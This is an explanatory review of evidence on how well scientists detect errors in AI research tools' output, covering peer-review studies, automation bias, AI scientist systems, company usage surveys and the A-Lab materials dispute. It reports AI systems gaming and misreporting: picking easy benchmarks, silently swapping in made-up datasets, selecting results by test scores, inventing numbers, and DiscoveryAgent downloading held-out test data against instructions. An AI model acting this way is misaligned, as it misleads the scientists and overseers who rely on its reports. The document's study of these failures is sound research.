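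The *BMJ* reviewers also varied a good deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If the reviewers had been equally good and had differed only by luck, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4 at most. Some must have been much more thorough or skilled than others.

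Peer review is an imperfect proxy for validation, because most reviewers work without training or reward, and a scientist who intends to build on a result has more reason to check it carefully. Still, a catch rate as low as 30 percent limits the harm that losing the skill can do. If a tool gets a share *p* of its results wrong and scientists catch 30 percent of the errors, 0.7*p* gets through. If the scientists lost all their checking skill, *p* would get through, but a new tool that made 30 percent fewer errors would bring the share back down to 0.7*p*. Where scientists catch 80 percent of errors, the new tool would have to make 80 percent fewer, so Bainbridge's argument matters most in fields where people now check well.

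People can do some checking with little experience if they know what to look for. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial took an online training module. Each then assessed one manuscript with a tool that led them through nine points, including whether the authors had switched their main outcome. Two specialists assessed the same manuscripts, and their judgments served as the correct answers. The newcomers classified an average of 6.39 of the nine points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review and 4.5 expected from random guessing.

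This result is mildly reassuring about newcomers who have never done the work by hand. It also concerns missing information, which AI checkers handled worst in Litvak's test. But a checklist covers only the faults its designers foresaw, and Bainbridge's operators were there to handle faults nobody had foreseen.

### Wrong advice from a machine

Those reviewers had not seen a machine rate the papers as sound, but a scientist who supervises an AI research tool usually sees its answer first. This invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself. The standard account is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, which distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and an error of commission occurs when a person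 follows the machine's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it.

Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation complacency and automation bias partly to how people divide their attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever the machine appears to be handling. Because the machine is usually right, this usually does no harm, and they check a little less the next time. Some people look at evidence that contradicts the machine but fail to take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

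Scientists with intact skills can still accept a wrong analysis because they saw the tool's answer before forming their own view, so this problem differs from skill decay. It also differs from the failure of vigilance that Bainbridge described, since it can happen on the first case of the day.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 20 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the very experienced 46 percent. The study predates the current generation of AI.

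More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group followed wrong advice much of the time. The gap between scores with right and wrong advice somewhat overstates the harm, because right advice also raises scores above what the radiologists would have managed alone. The radiologists had the image on screen next to the suggestion. A scientist reading an AI tool's finished analysis often has less evidence in view, because the raw data are in another file that the scientist must choose to open.

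### An early AI scientist

AI scientist systems carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the written paper. Sakana, a Tokyo start-up, announced one called the AI Scientist in 2024. Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested it independently on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025).

Five of the system's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) adds that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to save energy, but the system reported better accuracy while using more computing power. It also classed well-established techniques as new. Some manuscripts had missing figures, repeated sections or leftover placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here".

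Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They thought many reviewers who read only superficially would struggle to tell the manuscripts from human work, but did not test this. The system ran on a language model from May 2024, so its failure rate is a poor guide to current tools. The mix of errors is more instructive because some are much harder to find than others. Anyone who reads to the end will notice a missing conclusion, but to catch an invented number, a reader has to check it against the experiment's output.

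### Faults that the paper hides

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied the less visible kind of error in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a problem so that neither system could have encountered it before. In it, a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They set up conditions that would expose four faults.

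The first was poor benchmark choice, where a system tests its method on datasets that make the method look better than it is. Luo and colleagues gave the systems a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, with random names. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47 percent of the AI Scientist's choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

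Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage, in which a system trains on the data meant for its final test, by flipping 20 or 30 percent of the labels at random. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80 or 70 percent, but three of the AI Scientist's 20 runs reported 100 percent. The researchers found that the systems had not accessed the test data. In some runs, the systems had replaced the dataset with a smaller or made-up one, and the finished papers did not always mention it.

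The researchers found no deliberate metric misuse (reporting only the more flattering of two measures), but Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended on which one the instructions listed first.

Selective reporting was the most serious fault. A researcher who tries five methods should choose among them using training and validation data, and use the test data only once, to measure the winner. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the best candidate appeared to have the worst score. A system that chose properly would have picked the same candidate as before. The AI Scientist never picked the worst candidate in 200 trials with the true scores, but picked it in 49 percent of 200 trials with the reversed scores. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1 to 10 percent.

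Luo and colleagues tested how well a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such faults. No people took part in the test. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Fault | Right with the paper alone | Right with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
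| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as guessing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives figures from a 2026 version of the study that show the same pattern, 53.7 percent with the paper alone and 81.5 percent with records of the work.

The result does not measure how well a human expert would do, but part of it should apply to human experts too. If a system runs five experiments and writes up one, the other four may leave no trace in the paper, and even a skilled checker could not find them by reading it. This is a reason to keep logs, and it means some failures of supervision will have nothing to do with lost skill.

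The detector with full access would still be hard to use. It caught 78 percent of the faulty projects but also flagged 30 percent of the sound ones. If 10 of 100 real projects had a fault, the detector would flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones, and a scientist would have to check all 35 to find the 8. Luo and colleagues had to insert some faults by hand, especially data leakage and metric misuse, because the systems seldom or never committed them.

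### People with the code in front of them

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested how well people detect misrepresented results. DiscoveryAgent is an AI system that analyses data in rounds, lets a scientist choose the hypothesis for each round and records every step. The team had AI write a paper about one of its projects, which predicted how mutations change what proteins do. Language models then proposed 75 ways of misrepresenting the results. The team removed the easy ones, the duplicates and the nearly impossible ones, and planted the remaining 36.

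Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors. Four, chosen at random, got the paper and code but could not use AI. The other four also got the full record and an audit agent, a language model that could search the record and answer questions about it.

The four without AI reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error, for an average of 0.25 out of 36 each. The four with the audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched, for an average of 3.5 each.

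So having the code did little to help people who had to search it unaided. Luo and colleagues' detector had an easier task because its instructions named the fault to look for. The researchers had to decide which of many claims to doubt and trace each one through a lot of unfamiliar code. They also had harder errors to find than the *BMJ* reviewers did, so their far lower score does not mean that people are worse at checking AI-written papers than human-written ones.

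Even with the agent, people found only about a tenth of the errors. In a separate test, Queen and colleagues gave an AI auditor the project's record and 50 claims, half of them falsified. The auditor's F1 score, which is 1 when a checker flags every false claim and nothing else, was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it. The auditor had a numbered list of claims to check, while the people had an hour to review a paper using a chat window. Perhaps the people missed most of the errors because they never asked about them. This would fit Miao Dongjing's view that suspecting an error is a separate ability from correcting one, but Queen and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also did not have the agent review the paper by itself, so it is unclear how much the people contributed.

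Participants also helped with the checking when they had the agent. In one session, the agent reported a numerical error but withdrew the claim after the participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it. The group with the agent made 19 reports that matched no planted error, about as many as the 20 from the group without it. Some of these reports may have been correct, since an AI-written paper can contain errors besides the planted ones.

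However, sorting through an AI checker's comments can be a lot of work. The best system in Litvak's test made about 51 comments per paper. He checked only whether the comments matched the planted errors, so nobody knows how many of the rest were right.

Two errors that nobody planted show what expert supervision can overlook. In its protein project, DiscoveryAgent downloaded the held-out test data against its instructions, and an audit agent later traced the download to a particular round. In another project, a computational biologist chose the hypotheses over 13 rounds. A later audit found that in round 3 the system had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as related, which undermined the round's conclusion. A biologist who saw that rule would easily reject it, but it was in the code.

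The audit agent's developers ran the comparison between the two groups, which involved eight people. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but it could be much larger or smaller with other researchers or another paper.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, used many more people but planted no errors. Their system wrote 166 papers on AI without human help, and 55 volunteers returned 282 usable reviews of 140 of them. The reviewers had the code, logs and raw output, and were told to check the papers against them for problems such as invented results. They reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, or 28 percent. The true number is unknown, but it is at least 39 if all the reports were correct.

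Reviewers mostly reported integrity problems in papers they rated low. Those who gave a paper the lowest score flagged a problem 43.5 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for those who gave the highest score any paper received. Tang and colleagues conclude that the violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. But the same person rated the paper and looked for problems, so reviewers who liked a paper may have searched its logs less carefully and missed faults.

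In 210 of the 282 reviews, the reviewer disclosed using a language model, mostly to polish or summarise, which makes common-mode errors more likely.

### Redoing the work

Experts can also find errors in an AI tool's output by redoing the work. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested this on Kosmos, a system that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers, and then writes reports. They asked scientists to mark 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted, based on the scientists' own analysis or literature search. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

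They supported 79.4 percent of the statements. The rate was 85.5 percent (47 of 55) for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 percent (23 of 28) for statements about the literature, but only 57.9 percent (11 of 19) for those that combined the two into an interpretation. Because there were only 19 interpretations, the true rate for them could plausibly lie anywhere between 36 and 77 percent.

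Interpretations made up less than a fifth of the statements but accounted for 8 of the 21 errors. Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, think it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Catching that mistake takes someone who knows the field, because rerunning the code would not reveal it. The calculation can be correct even when the conclusion is overstated.

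The study measured how often Kosmos was wrong and treated the experts' answers as correct, so it gives a value for *p*, about 0.21, but not for *c*. If ordinary readers caught errors in these reports at the rate of the *BMJ* reviewers, about 14 percent of the statements would be wrong without anyone noticing. Models have improved since 2025, and a current system might do better.

An average run includes 166 data analyses. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for each, so repeating them all to check a run thoroughly would take about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work. Scientists will check a few statements and trust the rest, so whether they find the errors depends largely on which statements they choose.

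### One test per person

Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones AI tools make by themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training models on human approval pushes them towards work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain would be the ones people tend to miss. The paper does not test this argument. If it is right, people will catch fewer natural errors than these experiments suggest, though Queen and colleagues partly guarded against the problem by removing easy errors.

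Bainbridge's argument is about what happens to people over time, so a more important gap is that almost all of these experiments tested each person once. The *BMJ* reviewers are an exception, because the researchers also wanted to know whether training helped. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organization that works on scientific publishing, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than the control group soon after the training, but six months later there was no longer any evidence of a benefit. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

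That study comes closest, of those here, to measuring skill decay in validation itself. However, it involved no AI, and it concerns what people learned from a short course. A habit of checking built up over a career may last much longer.

None of the experiments with AI followed people over months of using a tool. The researchers who had the audit agent used it for an hour, and Queen and colleagues did not test them without it afterwards. Regular users might learn from such an agent where errors are easy to miss, or they might stop looking for errors themselves. The four researchers who worked without AI found one planted error in total, and a single session cannot show whether they would have found more a few years earlier.

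## Usage records and surveys of working scientists

In the tests with planted errors, people had agreed to look for mistakes. At work, scientists decide for themselves what to check, and even skilled checkers will miss most errors in work they don't examine. Between September and November 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use its products, combining usage records with a survey. The records show what scientists did inside the tool, while the surveys can also cover what they did elsewhere but rely on their memory and judgment.

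### The work scientists hand over

For Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues sorted 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 by field and task. About 129,000 took place on Claude, the company's general assistant, and the rest on its coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers compared each task's share of sessions with its estimated share of research time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, give these figures:

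| Task | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Scientists used Claude most for analysis and writing, and much less for gathering data, which is often physical work. If language models reduce how much practice scientists get, the loss should therefore appear in analysis before it appears in laboratory work. These records do not cover the robots that worry da Silva and colleagues.

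The share of sessions doesn't measure the share of work, because one session may be a single question about a regression that the scientist then runs alone, and another may be a whole analysis from raw data to figures. The estimates of research time are also rough, since they come from a catalogue of research tasks built with a language model. Use is very uneven across fields. Computer scientists are 4.3 percent of the world's researchers, but their field accounts for 32.7 percent of the Claude Code sessions, while chemists and medical researchers use Claude less than expected for their share of researchers.

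In OpenAI's study, Liao and colleagues counted messages instead of sessions, using more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and learning made up 28 percent of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication made up another 27 percent. Writing a literature review, which Musslick and colleagues give as an example of useful practice for a young scientist, involves both kinds of work.

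Scientists kept more of the work of choosing research questions. Liao and colleagues found that 68 percent of the scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages about research ideas, but only about 23 percent of such messages asked it to propose a research question. In about 35 percent, the scientist brought a specific problem, and in about 36 percent, an idea to refine. Some scientists also handed over checking. More than a quarter used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

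Google's study has the most data but is the least informative about supervision. Codreanu and colleagues started with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Software removed those that were unrelated to work or looked educational, kept those linked to occupations in which research is concentrated, and then selected the scientific ones. Scientific occupations accounted for a larger share of use than of employment. Removing interactions that looked educational makes the data less useful for studying part 3 of Bainbridge's argument, on skills that never form. A doctoral student who asks Gemini to explain a statistical method may look like a pupil doing homework, so the data may leave out some of the newcomers whose training is in question.

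### What a follow-up message reveals

Liao and colleagues came closest to measuring supervision. They counted a follow-up whenever a scientist asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, and found one after about a third of requests. The rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38 percent, and was 34 percent both for research software and for analysing evidence and theory.

A follow-up shows that the scientist wanted something more from the answer, but not that they doubted it. Requests for revision, such as asking for a shorter paragraph, may explain why writing has the highest rate. When a scientist does ask ChatGPT to check its answer, it may repeat its original mistake, which is a common-mode error.

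The requests without a follow-up are harder to interpret. The scientist may have run the code, opened the cited paper or compared the answer with a colleague's, and none of this would appear in the chat. Or the scientist may have pasted the answer into a draft without reading it. Suppose that 100 of 300 requests have a follow-up and that 40 of the follow-ups are real checks (the 40 is invented). The usage record would be the same whether the scientists checked the other 200 answers outside the chat, bringing the total checked to at least 80 percent, or did no checking outside the chat, leaving it at 13 percent.

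More encouragingly, within the same type of task, scientists followed up more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, so they evidently do not treat all output alike. But ChatGPT probably gives worse answers to such requests, so scientists who reacted only to obvious faults would also follow up on them more often. They would still miss the kind of fault that Luo and colleagues studied, which leaves no sign in the finished paper. The finding also does not show that experts check more than novices, because it concerns the expertise a request needs, not the expertise a scientist has.

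Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a study of about 400,000 programming sessions in Claude Code, with users from many occupations. Users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This may be because experts give clearer instructions or are more willing to let the tool run. Either way, they have more to check when it stops, and they did not make the decisions they are checking. They are like Bainbridge's operator without working storage (part 4), although they can take time to catch up.

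Repeating OpenAI's study in a few years would not show whether scientists had become complacent, because a lower follow-up rate could mean either that they checked less or that the answers needed less correction.

A better record would show what scientists accepted and why. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that authors who tell a journal they used AI need not say which of their decisions it influenced. He proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work, which others could check. This would capture some of the decisions that chat logs miss, but it could also become a formality, like the plant logs Bainbridge describes, in which operators wrote down numbers without noticing them.

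### Company data and automatic labels

All three companies sell the tools they studied. OpenAI employs two of its study's three authors and pays the third as a contractor. A company benefits if scientists appear both productive and careful, and outsiders usually cannot check its message counts. Anthropic has tried to address this by letting groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR study their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The company believes this was the first time outside researchers had published independent studies of an AI company's usage data. No one has yet done such a study of how scientists check the tools' work.

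The scientists in OpenAI's study had also signed up for a research plan with free access, so they were already interested in AI. The records cannot show how they compare with colleagues who avoid AI and who may be the ones still practicing their skills without it.

To protect privacy, software sorted the messages in OpenAI's study, and the researchers saw only the labels. Critics quoted by Xu object that this prevents anyone from checking the labels by hand. Anthropic's researchers tested their classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. It chose the right field 83 percent of the time and the right task 69 percent of the time. Task accuracy fell to 64 percent when they excluded transcripts that still contained the wording of the label. The broad pattern seems more reliable, since the study's main correlations changed by no more than 0.04 when the researchers kept only the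 sessions that the classifier had labelled with high confidence.

Even a modest error rate can distort a figure such as the share of requests with a follow-up. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 percent of cases in each direction. If scientists really follow up on 20 percent of easy requests and 40 percent of hard ones, the measured rates will be 26 and 42 percent, and the gap between them will shrink from 20 points to 16. Random errors of this kind would make OpenAI's finding understate the link between expertise and follow-up. But a classifier might also mistakenly label long, technical exchanges as showing both expertise and follow-up, which would exaggerate the link or even create it.

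### What scientists say about checking

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. The difficulty they named most often was the time it takes to check and correct output, which 45.4 percent reported. It is less clear why the other 54.6 percent did not name it. Some may use AI for tasks that need little checking, and others may not check the output at all.

Google's survey allows a rough estimate of how long scientists spend checking AI output. Its respondents reported saving nearly 7 hours a week by using AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), quotes Mihai Codreanu as saying that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves 7 hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. The remaining 54 percent spend a quarter or less.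 Mitchener and colleagues assumed that an expert would need two hours to repeat one of Kosmos's data analyses. At that rate, a typical scientist who saves time with AI could not repeat even one analysis a week in the time they report spending on checks. Much of what scientists use AI for, such as drafting text, needs less checking than that.

About 41 percent of the 637 scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, which fits Google DeepMind's argument that testing has not kept up with ideas. The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI.

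A randomized trial shows that AI tools can also lead scientists to use AI for checks. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited researchers in March 2026 who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them access to Claude Code for two months, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The group with access was more likely to use AI for robustness checks (39 percent against 28), which repeat an analysis with different reasonable choices to see whether the result holds. The gap was smaller for cleaning data (34 against 25) and for analysis itself (42 against 35).

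This is the strongest survey evidence here that access to a tool changes how researchers work, because access was assigned at random. It does not show that researchers with access did more checking overall, and some may have given the tool robustness checks that they used to program themselves. The group with access also started 14 percent more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers, so they had more work in progress to keep track of.

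Surveys by publishers cover more people in less detail. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, 2026) cites a 2025 Elsevier survey of researchers worldwide, in which 58 percent used AI tools at work, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Only 27 percent thought they had adequate training, and 22 percent of those in the United States expected AI to improve the quality of their work. Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers for *ExplanAItions* (2025) and found that 84 percent used AI, up from 57 percent. Estimates of use evidently depend a good deal on whom a publisher asks and how.

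In Wiley's survey, the share of researchers who worried about inaccurate or invented output also rose, from 51 to 64 percent. This does not fit the simple idea that people grow complacent as they use a machine more. However, researchers can worry about AI in general and still accept a particular answer it gives them.

The figure on training is also easy to misread. A course on how to use an AI tool could make many more researchers feel adequately trained without giving them any practice in the work the tool has taken over, which was Bainbridge's concern. Aiken and Batalis report that people in their group at Georgetown University used to spend months writing data-cleaning scripts and guides for human annotators, and now spend weeks or days designing prompts and validating the output.

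### Submissions to one conference

Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, suggest that the load on people who check research is growing. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 conference showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two. If the number of reviewers and their hours stayed the same, each paper would get less than half as much reviewing time.

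The count does not show how many of the papers AI helped to write or how many are wrong. But the program committee set experimental rules for the 2027 edition with the concern that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, as it explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Authors may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI.

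Each submission also needs a video in which an author explains the work. This rule tests the author's understanding, which a proof-checking program cannot do. It is an unusually direct response to the illusions of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe, because people who explain a proof aloud may notice gaps they had missed. However, an author can easily rehearse an explanation that an AI tool wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question.

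### Reports of lost skill

These surveys are more informative about time, training and accuracy than about lost skill. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that builds AI models, describes interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences that addressed skill more directly. Several said they check AI answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

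One early-career biologist was deliberately limiting their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to future students. The operators who switched their plant to manual at night did much the same, except that they were keeping up a skill they already had. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing. The interviews show that some scientists see the risk and act on it, but they don't show how common this is, because they covered only 17 people from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys.

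*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2025), the best-known survey on a related question, collected 936 examples of how 319 knowledge workers used generative AI in their jobs, though it did not focus on scientists. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants also described their effort shifting from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into their work. Lee and colleagues connect this to Bainbridge's argument that routine work provides practice for handling exceptions.

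The survey's results fit the argument but do not test it. Each person reported both their confidence in the AI and how much they thought, so the survey cannot show that one caused the other. An easy task could lead someone to trust the AI and also give them little to think about. People who put less effort into a task have also not necessarily lost ability. The colonoscopy studies had the same problem, since the doctors may have been less attentive rather than less skilled.

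Scientists' estimates of their own performance deserve some caution too. Those in OpenAI's survey estimated that the same work would take them about 1.9 times as long without AI, and coding about 2.8 times as long. Xu reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. A decline in their own checking should be even harder for scientists to judge, because they can time a task but don't know which errors they missed.

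Suppose an AI tool gets 10 of every 100 results wrong and a scientist finds 8 of them. Some years later the tool is no better, but the scientist is out of practice and finds only 4. To the scientist, the tool seems to make half as many mistakes as before. In a survey, that scientist would probably report trusting the tool more and spending less time on corrections. A colleague who had kept the skill, and whose tool had improved to 5 errors in 100, would also find 4 and could give the same answers.

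## Case reports from materials science, physics and cryptography

Unlike a survey, a case report can show whether a particular result was right, or what was wrong with it, if someone has checked it in detail. Three recent case reports concern a robotic laboratory, a physics paper and an attack on a cryptographic scheme.

Case reports like these cannot show how often supervision fails, because errors that nobody catches go unreported. A field with few reported errors may have good tools, or its readers may not be checking carefully. The experts who did the decisive checking in these three cases learned their fields before AI tools could do this kind of work, so their success is a poor guide to how well scientists who train with the tools will check the output.

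### How the A-Lab makes and identifies powders

The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

The team chose the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. They started with compounds that were predicted to be stable or nearly stable and were missing from the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements. Then they looked for earlier reports in a handbook and in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive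 heating in air, and the team picked 58 whose ingredients were easy to get. They believed nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar compounds, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, baked them for four hours and ground the product. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm used the results of earlier reactions to propose a new recipe. The laboratory tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 130 produced their target.

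To find out what it had made, the laboratory used X-ray diffraction. A crystal is a regular grid of atoms, and X-rays that bounce off its successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles. A powder therefore produces a series of peaks, whose positions depend on the distance between layers:

λ = 2*d* × sin *θ*

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* the distance between layers and *θ* the angle at which the X-rays strike them. Suppose the layers are 4.2 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and the wavelength is 1.54 ångströms, a common choice. Then sin *θ* is 0.183 and *θ* is about 10.6 degrees. Instruments report twice this angle, so the peak appears at about 21.1 degrees.

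Each scan took eight minutes. A neural network compared the peaks with simulated patterns and named the compounds most likely to be in the powder. A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern a proposed mixture would produce and adjusts details such as the atomic spacing and the share of each compound to match the measured pattern as closely as possible. When the match was poor, a person analysed the data.

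### Ordered and disordered crystals

The dispute over the A-Lab's results mainly concerns compositional disorder. Table salt is a grid of sodium and chlorine atoms, and potassium can take the place of sodium. In a mixed crystal, sodium and potassium sit at random on the same set of positions. Chemists call this crystal disordered, even though its atoms occupy a regular grid. Similarly, black and white floor tiles laid at random can have the same grid and the same number of each colour as a chessboard, but they lack its repeating pattern.

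An ordered arrangement of two kinds of atom repeats over a longer distance than a random one, which can add peaks to the X-ray pattern. X-rays scatter off electrons, so these peaks can be too weak to detect if the two atoms have nearly the same number of electrons, as tin (50) and antimony (51) do.

The usual stability calculations require a definite atom in every position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. A chemist who heats the same ingredients often gets the disordered version, which other chemists may have described decades ago. A search of the database can therefore turn up a compound that seems unreported but is an ordered version of a known one.

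### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised serious problems with the A-Lab paper on social media soon after it came out. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him and suggested a fuller analysis. They and five colleagues submitted it two months after the A-Lab paper appeared. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, discussed 43 products: the original 41 plus two that the Berkeley team had made with additional manual work. They concluded that none was a new material.

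The Berkeley team had classed 36 of the 43 materials as full successes and the other seven as partial, because in those seven the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found no evidence of the predicted ordered structure in 24 of the 36. Chemists already knew of a disordered version of each of these 24, and Leeman and colleagues judged that the A-Lab had probably made that version.

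A compound with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom shows how they reasoned. In the predicted structure, the two metals form a regular arrangement that should produce a peak at about 21.1 degrees, the one calculated above. The measured pattern has no such peak. It looks like a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. In such mixtures, the atomic spacing changes in proportion to the composition, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample had a spacing of 4.203, so nickel's share of the metal atoms was:

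(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

That is about one in four, the proportion the recipe should give. The ingredients had mixed as intended, but they lacked the order that would have made the product new.

Five other products were relatives of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had described disordered forms of all five in 1985 and 1986.

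Leeman and colleagues found other problems too. In half of the 36 full successes, the calculated pattern matched the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion about the compound or its purity. In eight, the Berkeley team had fitted a different structure from the one they had predicted. Three compounds were already in the catalogue of known crystals. Only one of the 36 had none of these problems.

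Recognising the likely alternatives took knowledge of chemistry. Leeman and colleagues knew, for example, that a close relative of one layered oxide of potassium and manganese forms when potassium permanganate breaks down above 800 °C. The A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000 °C, and the sample's main peaks matched those of the relative.

A chemist needs such knowledge even when the fit has a good score, because the score adds up mismatches over the whole pattern and one small missing peak hardly changes it. The missing peak hardly matters if it would have come from a minor impurity, but its absence can refute the claim if it is the only sign that would distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one.

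The A-Lab's refinement program had learned only to improve the score. According to the supplement to their paper, Szymanski and colleagues rewarded it for doing so in few steps and trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the program's work was at a "completely novice human level".

Leeman and colleagues also worked from poor data. They had to reconstruct the measured patterns from published graphs, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. For one compound of magnesium, vanadium and copper, even a skilled analyst could not have determined from the A-Lab's scans whether the compound was ordered, because the scans started at 10 degrees and the peak that would reveal order lies at 9.3.

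### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who supervised the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 and offered additional data in support of the compounds. He wrote that he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but that the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, rather than what a person could do outside it.

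*Nature* published an *Author Correction* in January 2026, just over two years after the paper. In it, Szymanski and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive because X-ray diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from known compounds. They removed a further compound because they had included it in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The success rate fell from 71 percent (41 of 58) to 63 percent (36 of 57). The critics had also examined 36 full successes, but this is a coincidence, since their list left out the partial successes and included the two compounds that people had helped to make.

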